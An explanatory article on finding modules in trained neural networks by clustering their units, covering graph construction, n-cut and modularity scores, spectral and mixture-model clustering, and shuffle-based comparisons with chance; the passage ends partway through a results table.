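# Finding functional modules in trained neural networks by clustering their hidden units

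## How a network becomes a graph and how the graph is divided

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the output layer holds the answer, such as a score for each object the image might show. The layers between them are called hidden layers. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases, starting from random values, until the outputs are right on most examples. Nobody assigns a role to any particular unit, and reading the trained weights reveals little about what each unit contributes.

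In a fully connected network, each neuron receives a number from every neuron in the previous layer. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, have channels instead of individual neurons. Each channel applies one small filter at every position of the image and records how strongly the filter's pattern appears there. Here, "unit" means a single hidden neuron in a fully connected network or a whole channel in a convolutional one.

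Even small networks are too big to understand weight by weight. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers of handwritten digits with 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs, for a total of 1,818 units and almost 400,000 weights. If the units fell into a dozen groups, each with its own function and few strong connections to the others, a researcher could study each group separately and then combine the findings. To look for such groups, researchers can represent the network as a graph, a set of nodes with edges between them, and split it with the methods that network scientists use to find circles of friends in social networks. Network scientists call such groups communities. "Cluster" means the same thing, a group that an algorithm returns, and implies nothing about what the group does. A partition is a division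 of all the nodes into clusters that do not overlap.

Calling a group of units a "module" is a stronger claim, and the word has two senses that need not coincide. A structural module is a cluster with strong connections inside it and weak connections to the rest of the network, so it can be identified from the weights alone. A functional module is a group of units that together perform an identifiable sub-task, such as processing the left half of an image. Identifying one requires evidence of what the units do, and the most direct evidence comes from lesioning the group, which means switching it off and measuring what the network can no longer do. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single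 neurons suggest*, apply the same standard to artificial networks.

The usefulness of this approach depends on whether structural modules are also functional ones, because the clusters take little compute to find but people want to know the functions. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, expect the two to correspond but describe the relationship as unclear.

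### Weight graphs and similarity graphs

The most direct graph of a network is its weight graph. Filan and colleagues make every unit a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and connect units in adjacent layers with edges whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels. A small square of weights connects two channels in adjacent layers, and the strength of the edge is the sum of the absolute values in that square. (Using the square root of the sum of squares instead gave essentially the same results.) For convolutional networks, they leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

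The adjacency matrix $A$ represents the graph, with one row and one column per unit. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between units $i$ and $j$, or 0 if there is none. The degree of unit $i$, $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$, is the total strength of its edges. The volume of a group $X$, $\mathrm{vol}(X)$, is the sum of its members' degrees, and $W(X,Y)$ is the total strength of the edges from $X$ to another group $Y$.

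A weight graph omits the biases and the direction of computation. The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary, since in many networks one can rescale weights without changing any output. Perhaps the most serious problem is that taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network trained to pick the stronger of two noisy signals. The network developed two groups of units, with mostly positive weights inside each group and mostly negative weights between them. Absolute values would turn that mutual inhibition into a strong tie between the groups, so the paper scores its partitions with a measure that keeps the signs.

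To build a similarity graph, the researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, records the activations, and joins each pair of units by an edge weighted by how similar their responses are, for example by the absolute value of their correlation. Lange and colleagues build a separate graph for each hidden layer and set each unit's similarity to itself to zero. Two units can share a strong edge even if no weight connects them, and a different set of inputs can produce a different graph from the same network. Lange and colleagues call the clusters found in these graphs functional modules. The clusters are only candidates for modules in the stricter sense of groups with an identifiable sub-task, because units can respond similarly without performing such a task together.

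The two graphs can also show different degrees of separation in the same network. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another from one time step to the next, and penalized information shared between designated groups of units. The separation appeared earlier in training, and more clearly, in the correlations between units than in the weights. Because the penalty acted directly on shared information, this order may be different in networks trained without it.

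Both graphs use individual units as nodes, but results from Saha and colleagues give reason to doubt that choice. They trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and tried to separate two tasks that have no computation in common. Assigning whole units to tasks worked well in networks with a softplus nonlinearity but failed completely in those with tanh, which scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. After a linear change of coordinates, which mixes the units into new combinations, the same tanh networks scored 0.47. The two tasks were separable, but each occupied directions in activation space that involved many units at once. No algorithm can capture that arrangement by partitioning units, so a failure to find modules among the units leaves open whether the network has any.

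### Two scores for a partition

To choose among partitions an algorithm needs a score. The obvious candidate is the total strength of the edges that a partition cuts, but von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, points out that minimising it often just splits one node off from all the others. The normalised cut, or n-cut, corrects for this by dividing by the volume of each cluster:

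$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $\bar X_i$ stands for all units outside $X_i$. Each term is the share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster, so the n-cut lies between 0 and $k$, and low values mean good separation. Filan and colleagues offer a way to picture it. Pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its units, with stronger edges more likely. The n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that this edge leads out of the cluster.

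The other common score is the modularity score $Q$, which comes from Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It compares the edge weight inside clusters with the amount to expect by chance. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, write it in a form that carries over directly to weighted edges:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{\alpha}\sum_{i,j\in\alpha}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)$$

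Here $\alpha$ runs over the clusters and $m$ is the total edge weight of the graph. The subtracted term is the expected edge weight between $i$ and $j$ if edges were placed at random while every node kept its degree. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) describes this expectation as reflecting the degrees and no community structure. $Q$ is 0 for a partition that does no better than chance and for the trivial partition that puts every node in a single cluster. Its maximum is 1. Because of the subtraction, $Q$ can be used to compare partitions with different numbers of clusters. The n-cut is unsuitable for this because a single cluster containing every node has a perfect n-cut of 0.

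A high $Q$ can reflect real groups in a network. Newman and Girvan applied their method to friendships in a 34-person karate club that later split after a quarrel. The best division into two had a $Q$ of about 0.4 and matched the actual split with at most one person misplaced. But Lange and colleagues warn that "modularity" in this sense differs in important ways from what engineers mean by modular design. $Q$ measures how edges cluster and contains no information about sub-tasks.

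A small example network has two inputs, $a_1$ and $b_1$, two hidden units, $a_2$ and $b_2$, and two outputs, $a_3$ and $b_3$. The edges $a_1$–$a_2$, $a_2$–$a_3$, $b_1$–$b_2$ and $b_2$–$b_3$ each have weight 3. The four edges between an $a$-unit and a $b$-unit each have weight 1. So the inputs and outputs have degree 4, the hidden units have degree 8, and the total edge weight is 16.

The split into $a$-units and $b$-units gives two clusters, each with a volume of 4 + 8 + 4 = 16. The four edges between the clusters have a total weight of 4, so the n-cut is 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5. For $Q$, the edges inside each cluster have a total weight of 6, which is counted in both directions to give 12. The weight expected by chance is 16 × 16 / 32 = 8. The excess is 4 per cluster and 8 in all, so $Q$ is 8/32 = 0.25.

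| Split | Edge weight cut | Volumes | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$-units / $b$-units | 4 | 16 and 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $a_1$ alone / all others | 4 | 4 and 28 | 1.14 | −0.03 |
| hidden units / all others | 16 | 16 and 16 | 2 | −0.5 |

Splitting off the single input $a_1$ cuts as much edge weight as the sensible split does, and only dividing by volume distinguishes the two. Separating the hidden units from everything else is the worst possible two-way split, because every edge in the graph joins a hidden unit to an input or an output and is therefore cut. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) notes that a large negative $Q$ may indicate groups with few edges inside them and many between them. The layers of a feedforward network, where computation runs only from input to output, are such groups.

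Units in the same layer of such a network share no edges in its weight graph, so a good cluster has to span layers, as the chain from $a_1$ through $a_2$ to $a_3$ does. Two hidden units in one layer can end up in the same cluster only because they have strong connections to the same units above or below. In a similarity graph of a single layer, all edges lie within the layer, and the clusters divide it up. Because clusters in the weight graph span layers and those in the similarity graph lie within one, the two partitions are not directly comparable. In recurrent networks, however, hidden units in the same layer do have weights between them.

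### How algorithms search for a good partition

With six units one can check every split. With 1,818 there are far too many, and finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Spectral clustering replaces the problem with an easier one. The version that Filan and colleagues use goes as follows, for a chosen number of clusters $k$:

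1. Put the degrees on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix $D$, and compute the normalised Laplacian $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A)$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per unit, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue.
3. Give each unit $k$ coordinates, namely its entries in the $k$ eigenvectors. Every unit is now a point in a $k$-dimensional space.
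4. Group the points with k-means, a simple procedure that places $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

Why should eigenvectors have anything to do with cuts? von Luxburg derives the connection, and it is easiest to follow for two clusters $X$ and $\bar X$. Give every unit $i$ a number $f_i$: the positive value $\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(\bar X)/\mathrm{vol}(X)}$ if it belongs to $X$, and the negative value $-\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(X)/\mathrm{vol}(\bar X)}$ if it does not. A short calculation then gives

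$$\text{n-cut}(X,\bar X)=\frac{\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i f_i^2}$$

Edges inside a cluster add nothing to the numerator, because their two ends have the same number, while each edge between clusters adds to it in proportion to its strength. Finding the lowest n-cut means finding the best $f$ that takes only two values, and this restriction makes the problem hard. If each $f_i$ can instead be any real number, subject only to $\sum_i d_i f_i = 0$ (which rules out giving all units the same number), then the best $f$ is the eigenvector of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue, and the fraction equals that eigenvalue. Standard software computes this eigenvector quickly. The same argument for more clusters leads to the first $k$ eigenvectors, and k-means then uses their real-valued entries to assign each unit to a cluster.

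In the six-unit network the eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 is constant, so it does not distinguish the units. The eigenvector for 0.5 is +1 on every $a$-unit and −1 on every $b$-unit, so it already separates the two groups before k-means is applied. Because dropping a restriction can only lower a minimum, no two-way split can have an n-cut below 0.5. The split into $a$-units and $b$-units has an n-cut of exactly 0.5, so it is the best one.

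The n-cut can also be understood through a random walk. Suppose a walker steps from unit to unit, taking each edge with a probability proportional to its strength. von Luxburg shows that the n-cut of two clusters is the probability that a walker in one cluster leaves it on the next step, plus the same probability for the other cluster. In the six-unit network, a walker on any $a$-unit steps to a $b$-unit with probability 1/4, and vice versa, so the n-cut is again 0.5. If the hidden units are split from the rest, every step goes from one cluster to the other, so the n-cut is 2.

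The method seldom works as well on larger graphs, and von Luxburg stresses that its result is not guaranteed to be close to the true optimum. For one family of ladder-shaped graphs, a close relative of the method always cuts the ladder lengthwise through many rungs, although cutting the two rails would be enough. The user also has to choose the number of clusters, $k$. Filan and colleagues chose 12 and repeated some of their experiments with other values. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) follows a common rule and sets $k$ at the widest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. The rule does not determine $k$ for the six-unit network, because four of the five gaps tie for widest at 0.5.

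Algorithms that maximise $Q$ also determine the number of clusters. Maximising $Q$ is NP-hard too, and the most popular approximate method is the Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced and tested on the phone records of 2.6 million Belgian customers. It starts with every node in its own cluster. It goes through the nodes one by one, moving each to the neighbouring cluster that raises $Q$ the most, until no single move increases $Q$. Then it merges each cluster into one large node and starts again on the smaller graph.

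Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that Louvain can produce disconnected clusters. A node that holds a cluster together can move away and leave behind two pieces with no edge between them, and Louvain has no step that would separate the pieces. In their tests, up to 25% of the clusters were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Their Leiden algorithm adds a step that can split clusters before the merging, and they prove that its clusters are always connected. Neither algorithm removes the weaknesses of $Q$, such as its tendency to absorb small clusters into larger ones.

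### Why a score needs a comparison with chance

All these algorithms return clusters whether or not the graph has any worth finding. Suppose that all eight edges of the six-unit network weigh 2. The total is still 16, but $a_1$ is now no more closely tied to $a_2$ than to $b_2$. Spectral clustering with $k = 2$ still returns two clusters, and which two depends on arbitrary details of the computation. In this case the score does reveal the lack of clusters, because the lowest possible n-cut has risen from 0.5 to 1 and no partition has a $Q$ above 0.

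Real graphs have chance irregularities, which are enough to produce a good modularity score, $Q$. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered a graph of 200 nodes in which every pair has the same 2% chance of a link, so that each node has about four links. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group. The best division into seven puts about 36 inside each, giving a $Q$ of roughly 0.5. This completely random graph therefore scores in the middle of the 0.3 to 0.7 range that Newman and Girvan had given as usual for networks with strong communities.

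$Q$ subtracts the value expected by chance for one fixed partition, but the algorithm reports the best of an enormous number of partitions, some of which will fit chance patterns in any graph. In *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025), maximising $Q$ found at least two communities in every generated network of ten or more nodes, and in every randomised version of those networks. Finding communities can therefore mean little. *Resolution limit in community detection* concludes that a value of $Q$ is meaningful only when compared with the value for a random graph of the same size.

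It is harder to choose the random graph for a neural network. Lange and colleagues doubt that the chance model inside $Q$, which network scientists designed for links that are either present or absent, suits a graph of similarities between units, and they compare their trained networks with 500 untrained ones. In a weight graph, a few very strong weights among many weak ones can lower the n-cut wherever they are. In their shuffle test, Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with copies whose weights they have randomly rearranged within each layer, so that only the arrangement of the weights can make a difference.

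## Grouping units with similar connections, layer by layer

*Cluster detection algorithm in neural networks* (Meunier and Paugam-Moisy, 2006) adapted Newman and Girvan's clustering method to directed graphs. It tested the method on a network of spiking neurons that steered a virtual robot. The adapted method merges two clusters only if directed paths run both ways between them. On the robot's network it reached a $Q$ of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the original method. In a feedforward network no path leads back, so the same rule would leave every unit in its own cluster.

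*Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) introduced a method for grouping units within each layer of a trained feedforward network. Units in the same layer have no connections to each other, so methods that look for densely connected groups don't work there. The method instead groups two units of a layer together if they connect to the same units in the layer below and in the layer above.

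The idea of grouping nodes with similar connections comes from Newman and Leicht's *Mixture models and exploratory analysis in networks*. They wanted to find structure in a network without deciding beforehand what kind to look for. Their method divides a karate club's social network into the same groups the club later split into, and it also works on graphs whose edges run mostly between groups. The groups in these graphs are not structural modules, because their members may have no connections to one another, like employees who never meet but take orders from the same people and deliver to the same customers.

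### From weights to groups

Ordinary training leaves few weights at exactly zero, so almost every unit has some connection to every unit in the next layer. Watanabe and colleagues therefore train their networks with an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\sum|\omega|$ to the prediction error, where the sum is over all weights $\omega$ and $\lambda$ is a constant. A weight that does little to reduce the error shrinks towards zero.

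The next step turns each remaining weight into a link if its absolute value is at least $\xi$, a threshold that the researcher chooses. For a given layer, $A_{ik}$ is now 1 if unit $k$ has a link to unit $i$ in the layer below and 0 otherwise, and $B_{kj}$ is defined the same way for unit $j$ in the layer above. The method makes no further use of the weights' strengths or signs.

To find the groups, Watanabe and colleagues fit a mixture model, a statistical model in which each unit belongs to one of several hidden groups and each group has its own typical pattern of links. The model has three sets of parameters:

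- $\pi_c$ is the probability that a unit belongs to group $c$.
- $\tau_{c,i}$ is the probability that a link from the layer below to a member of group $c$ comes from unit $i$.
- $\tau'_{c,j}$ is the probability that a link from a member of group $c$ to the layer above goes to unit $j$.

The researcher knows neither the groups nor these probabilities, but either would be easy to estimate from the other. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two. It first uses the current parameters to work out how likely each unit $k$ is to belong to each group $c$:

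$$q_{k,c}=\frac{\pi_c\prod_i \tau_{c,i}^{A_{ik}}\prod_j (\tau'_{c,j})^{B_{kj}}}{\sum_s \pi_s\prod_i \tau_{s,i}^{A_{ik}}\prod_j (\tau'_{s,j})^{B_{kj}}}$$

Then it re-estimates the parameters, counting each of the layer's $l$ units towards group $c$ in proportion to $q_{k,c}$:

$$\pi_c=\frac{1}{l}\sum_k q_{k,c},\qquad \tau_{c,i}=\frac{\sum_k q_{k,c}A_{ik}}{\sum_{k,h} q_{k,c}A_{hk}},\qquad \tau'_{c,j}=\frac{\sum_k q_{k,c}B_{kj}}{\sum_{k,h} q_{k,c}B_{kh}}$$

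In the six-unit network, a threshold of $\xi = 2$ keeps the four weights of 3 and discards the four weights of 1. Hidden unit $a_2$ is then linked only to $a_1$ and $a_3$, and $b_2$ only to $b_1$ and $b_3$. Suppose the algorithm starts with two equally likely groups, where group 1 has probabilities of 0.6 for $a_1$ and $a_3$ and 0.4 for $b_1$ and $b_3$, and group 2 has the reverse. The probability that $a_2$ belongs to group 1 is then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. It rises to 84% and then 96% over the next two rounds, as does the probability that $b_2$ belongs to group 2. If all the probabilities start out equal, they never change, so the algorithm needs a random start.

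If $\xi = 1$ instead, all eight weights count as links. Units $a_2$ and $b_2$ then have identical connections, and no number of rounds can separate them. The weights are the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of threshold alone decides whether this layer has one group or two.

EM can also settle on a local optimum, so Watanabe and colleagues run it ten times per layer from random starting values, for 200 rounds each time, and keep the run that fits best. They then put each unit in its most probable group. The researcher must choose the number of groups in advance.

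Finally, to simplify the picture, they replace the many links between two groups in adjacent layers with a single "bundled connection". They give four rules for when to draw one. The loosest draws a bundle wherever at least one pair of units has a link. The second requires that the share of possible pairs with a link reach a second threshold, $\zeta$. With $\zeta = 0.3$, a group of 10 units and a group of 20 need 60 links out of a possible 200. The third rule then keeps only the bundles that are the strongest for at least one of their two groups, and the fourth keeps only those that are the strongest for both.

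### Recovering three merged problems

Watanabe and colleagues first tested the method on a case with a known answer. They created three small random networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs, and removed the weaker weights. They fed independent random inputs to each network and recorded its outputs with a little added noise. Then they merged the three datasets into one, with 45 inputs and 45 outputs, and trained a new network with 45 hidden units on it. The merged data did not mark the boundaries between the three problems, but the method split every layer of the new network into the right three groups.

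They then made the problems overlap by adding cross-links to the networks that generated the data. Each cross-link joined a whole group of units in one network to a group in the next layer of another. Twelve cross-links were possible, six on each side of the hidden layer. The method still found nearly the right groups with up to seven cross-links but failed with eight or more. By then, some groups in the same layer were linked to largely the same units, so they were hardly distinct by the method's own definition.

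The test shows that the method can find separate problems if training has kept them separate. But Watanabe and colleagues set the number of groups to three, the correct answer. For the cross-link results, they draw one network for each number of cross-links and don't score how well the groups match the problems. The sparse training may also have been essential. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) trained networks on tasks built from smaller sub-functions and found that conventional training alone did not produce a structure that matched them. The modules became detectable only after repeated pruning of units and edges.

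### Does a high Q go with a low error?

Watanabe and colleagues also suggested that the modularity score $Q$ of the groups could help to predict a network's generalisation error, which is its error on examples not used in training. The same training procedure can produce better or worse networks depending on the random starting weights.

$Q$ is higher when more edges fall inside groups, but these groups have no internal edges. Watanabe and colleagues therefore compute $Q$ on a different graph, in which the edge between two units is weighted by the number of units linked to both. Their values cannot be compared with $Q$ computed on the weight graph.

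They used a smaller version of the merged problem, with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs. For each of nine combinations of the penalty $\lambda$ and the threshold $\xi$, they computed the correlation $R$ between $Q$ and generalisation error over 300 trained networks. A negative $R$ means that networks with clearer groups tended to make smaller errors.

| Threshold $\xi$ | $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ | $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ | $\lambda = 10^{-7}$ |
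|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| 0.3 | −0.43 | −0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | −0.44 | −0.55 |

Eight of the nine correlations are negative, but their size depends heavily on the two settings, and the correlation disappears with the strongest penalty and the highest threshold. Even at −0.61, $Q$ accounts for little more than a third of the variation in error.

The task also makes a negative correlation between $Q$ and error more likely. As Watanabe and colleagues explain, each output depends on only one of the three sets of inputs, so any connection between the sets is a mistake, and a network with fewer such connections should have both a higher $Q$ and a lower error. The result is therefore little evidence about tasks whose parts interact.

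To test related inputs, they mixed the first set of inputs into the other two in a proportion $\alpha$. The correlation between $Q$ and error was −0.72 at $\alpha = 0.1$, stronger than with independent inputs, and still −0.59 at 0.5. It weakened to about −0.3 at 0.6 and 0.7, was near zero at 0.8 (−0.014) and was slightly positive at 0.9 (0.14). The inputs are highly dependent at these larger values of $\alpha$. By the mixing formula, an input in the second set correlates at 0.71 with its counterpart in the first when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and at 0.97 when it is 0.8. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a network can use either to predict an output, so a good network need not keep the sets apart.

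The only test on real data used statistics for 1,905 Japanese municipalities. The network had 24 inputs, such as total population and the number of post offices, and 18 outputs, such as births, divorces and unemployed people. Watanabe and colleagues trained it 300 times on half the municipalities and tested it on the rest. The correlation between $Q$ and generalisation error was −0.028, which is effectively zero.

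One likely reason is that most of these inputs are counts that grow with the size of the municipality, so they depend strongly on one another. The problem also may not consist of separate parts. The settings could matter too, since Watanabe and colleagues asked for five groups per layer and used a threshold of 0.5, and the threshold had already made a large difference on the artificial problem. A single correlation is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but $Q$ did not help identify the better networks on the only practical data set they tried.

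Later work has not settled the matter, partly because it measures different things. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) built graphs from activation patterns at 20 points during training and found that modularity correlated positively with both training and test accuracy, most strongly in later layers. But accuracy normally rises during training, so anything else that rises during training will correlate with it. *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (2025) built the communities into the wiring before training and found the opposite tendency, with lower classification error when more links ran between communities. Watanabe and colleagues compared trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights, which neither of these later studies does.

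The municipality network also shows that the groups themselves are hard to check. In the network with the lowest error, one group of outputs contained births, deaths, marriages, divorces and unemployed people, and the network predicted it mainly from a group of inputs that included households and people moving away. That sounds plausible, but the algorithm would have returned five groups per layer for any network. Watanabe and colleagues report that only some groups were robust and that network analysis had no statistical test for judging such a result.

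### Measuring what each group does

A follow-up paper, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018), explains that the simplified picture changed greatly depending on the threshold for bundling connections, and so did the role a reader would assign to each group. Nobody knew the best threshold. Even a good picture showed only which inputs and outputs a group was connected to, not how much they mattered.

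The follow-up therefore measures each group's role by running the network. To find the effect of input $i$ on group $c$, it replaces that input with its average value in every example and records how much the activations in the group change. To find the effect of group $c$ on output $j$, it holds all the group's units at their average activations and records how much the output changes:

$$v^{\text{in}}_{ic}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\in c}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(o_k^{(m)}-z_k^{(m)}\right)^2},\qquad v^{\text{out}}_{cj}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(y_j^{(m)}-z_j^{(m)}\right)^2}$$

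Here $m$ runs over the $n$ training examples, $o_k$ is the normal activation of unit $k$, $y_j$ is the normal value of output $j$, and $z$ is the corresponding value after the replacement. The second measure is a mild form of lesion, since the group stays at a constant level and passes on no information about the input. Neither measure uses the bundling threshold, but the groups still depend on $\xi$ and on the chosen number of groups. Large groups also tend to score higher than small ones on $v^{\text{in}}$, because it adds up the changes over all members.

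The follow-up also replaces the mixture model. In the original model, each group's link probabilities must add up to one, so a group without links is impossible. The new model, from Wang and Lai's *Detecting groups of similar components in complex networks* (2008), gives every possible link its own probability between 0 and 1. Units without links can therefore form a group, and missing links count as evidence just as present ones do. Watanabe and colleagues also separate positive from negative weights, which distinguishes units that excite their neighbours from units that inhibit them.

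In a network with two hidden layers trained on a new version of the three merged problems, each group responded to the inputs of one problem and affected that problem's outputs. The results on less artificial tasks were harder to interpret. One network predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrots from their prices over the previous 36 months. In its second hidden layer, one group mainly served the prediction for taro and another the predictions for radish and carrots. A second network classified simple drawings of ten shapes, such as hearts, arrows and crosses. Several groups in the same layer used similar parts of the image or contributed to similar sets of shapes, and Watanabe and colleagues concede that this made it difficult to give each group a specific role. The measures also show only the strength of an effect, so they can show that a group uses the pixels at the top centre of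 the image to recognise a ribbon, but not whether it responds to ink or blank space there.

Two further papers from the same laboratory address these difficulties. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, describes each unit by its correlations with every input and output, which can be positive or negative, and merges similar units step by step into a tree. The tree contains a partition for every possible number of groups, but Watanabe acknowledges that there is no way to tell which clustering criterion represents the network best. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, split the network's behaviour into several principal tasks and measure how much each unit contributes to each task.

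*Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community* (Lan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the signed mixture model but tries every number of groups from 1 to 20 and picks the one with the best score. The score combines a variant of $Q$ with measures of how similarly the units in a group behave. In a digit classifier with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, this gave 14, 15 and 10 groups. Switching off one group in the first layer lowered accuracy on the digit 3 by about 33%, and on the digits 1 and 2 by between 5% and 6%. To interpret these drops, one would need to know how much accuracy falls when the same number of randomly chosen units is switched off.

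Lan and colleagues' second network, which tells cats from dogs, allows a rough comparison of this kind. For its convolutional layers, they derive the links from how similar the channels' outputs are rather than from the weights. The 64 channels of the second layer fell into groups of 47, 14 and 3. Switching off the group of 47 left accuracy unchanged at 98.7%, whereas switching off the other 17 channels reduced it to 69.9%, when guessing would give 50%. So the partition separated channels that mattered from channels that did not, but it was less successful at separating channels by function. Switching off only one of the two smaller groups lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points in one case and 0.6 in the other, far less than the 28.8 points lost when both were off, so each group could largely make up for the loss of the other.

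## Whether trained image classifiers are more clustered than chance

Watanabe and colleagues had no way to tell whether their groups were better than the ones the same algorithm would find in a network with no real structure. Filan and colleagues' *Clusterability in Neural Networks* provides a way to test this for the weight graphs of image classifiers. The paper replaced an earlier one, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used fewer clusters. Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), restates the experiments.

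### The shuffle test

Filan and colleagues train a network, turn it into a weight graph, split the graph into 12 clusters with spectral clustering, and compute the n-cut. The lower the n-cut, the more absolutely clusterable they call the network. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster. Randomly assigning units to 12 clusters of equal volume would give an n-cut of about 11, with eleven twelfths (92%) of the weight leaving. Spectral clustering does slightly better even on untrained networks, giving n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, which means 85% to 87% of the weight leaves.

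Relative clusterability is how low a network's n-cut is compared with the n-cuts of its shuffled copies, clustered in the same way. Filan and colleagues make 50 copies of each network, and each copy keeps the zeros and large weights of every layer but changes their positions. A network passes here if its n-cut is lower than that of every copy, which corresponds to a p-value just under 0.02.

In convolutional networks they shuffle the edges between channels after building the graph, which moves each small square of weights as a whole.

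In a trained network, some units have strong weights throughout and others have weak ones, and shuffling evens out these differences. The shuffle test therefore cannot show whether a network differs from its shuffled copies because its units form separate groups or because they are unequal in strength.

The main experiments use the fully connected network with four hidden layers of 256 units each, trained on either MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. Filan and colleagues trained the network for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, then pruned it over another 20 epochs by permanently setting its weakest weights to zero until 90% of all weights were zero. They chose pruning because pressure to save connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biological networks. Accuracy on new images was about 98% for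 the digits and 87% to 89% for the clothing.

### Fully connected networks pass, mostly by a small margin

The table shows average results for pruned networks trained on the digits. Dropout switches off a random half of the units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. The L1 penalty, which Watanabe and colleagues also used, pushes weights towards zero.

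| Training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Weight leaving, trained | Weight leaving, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 83.8% | 22.7% |

Networks trained without the penalty are more clustered than their shuffled copies. But their clusters are far from being structural modules, because about 74% of the edge weight leaves its cluster in the plain networks and about 70% in those trained with dropout.

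The shuffled copies also show where the fall in n-cut comes from. In plain networks, n-cut fell by 1.4, from about 10.3 before training to 8.88 after pruning. Their shuffled copies had an n-cut of 9.18, which is 1.1 below the starting value. So roughly four fifths of the fall comes from having many zeros and a few large weights, and one fifth from how the weights are arranged. With dropout, the arrangement accounts for nearly half.

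Dropout made networks more clustered, though *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* points out that one might expect the opposite, since a unit that cannot rely on any particular input should spread its weights over many. The paper found almost no overlap between the n-cuts of networks trained with and without dropout on the same data, and it left the reason as an open question.

L1 training reverses the result. The trained networks are hardly more clustered than untrained ones, while their shuffled copies have extremely low n-cuts. These low n-cuts are probably a trivial effect of shuffling the few strong weights that the L1 penalty leaves. Scattering those weights at random can leave small groups of units almost disconnected from the rest, and each such group adds almost nothing to the n-cut. In the trained network, the strong weights are more likely to link up because a unit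 is only useful if it has both inputs and outputs.

Filan describes the same problem in some networks trained with an L2 penalty, which penalises the squares of the weights. Their n-cuts were close to zero because small groups of units were effectively cut off from everything else. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, reasoning that the low values did not reflect the bulk of the network. That is reasonable, but the problem shows that a very low n-cut can result from a few disconnected units. Both penalties lowered the n-cut before pruning but not after, when they made networks less clustered relative to their copies.

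The 2020 paper used four clusters instead of 12, trained ten networks per setting, and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. It also covered fully connected networks trained on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Data | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
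| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
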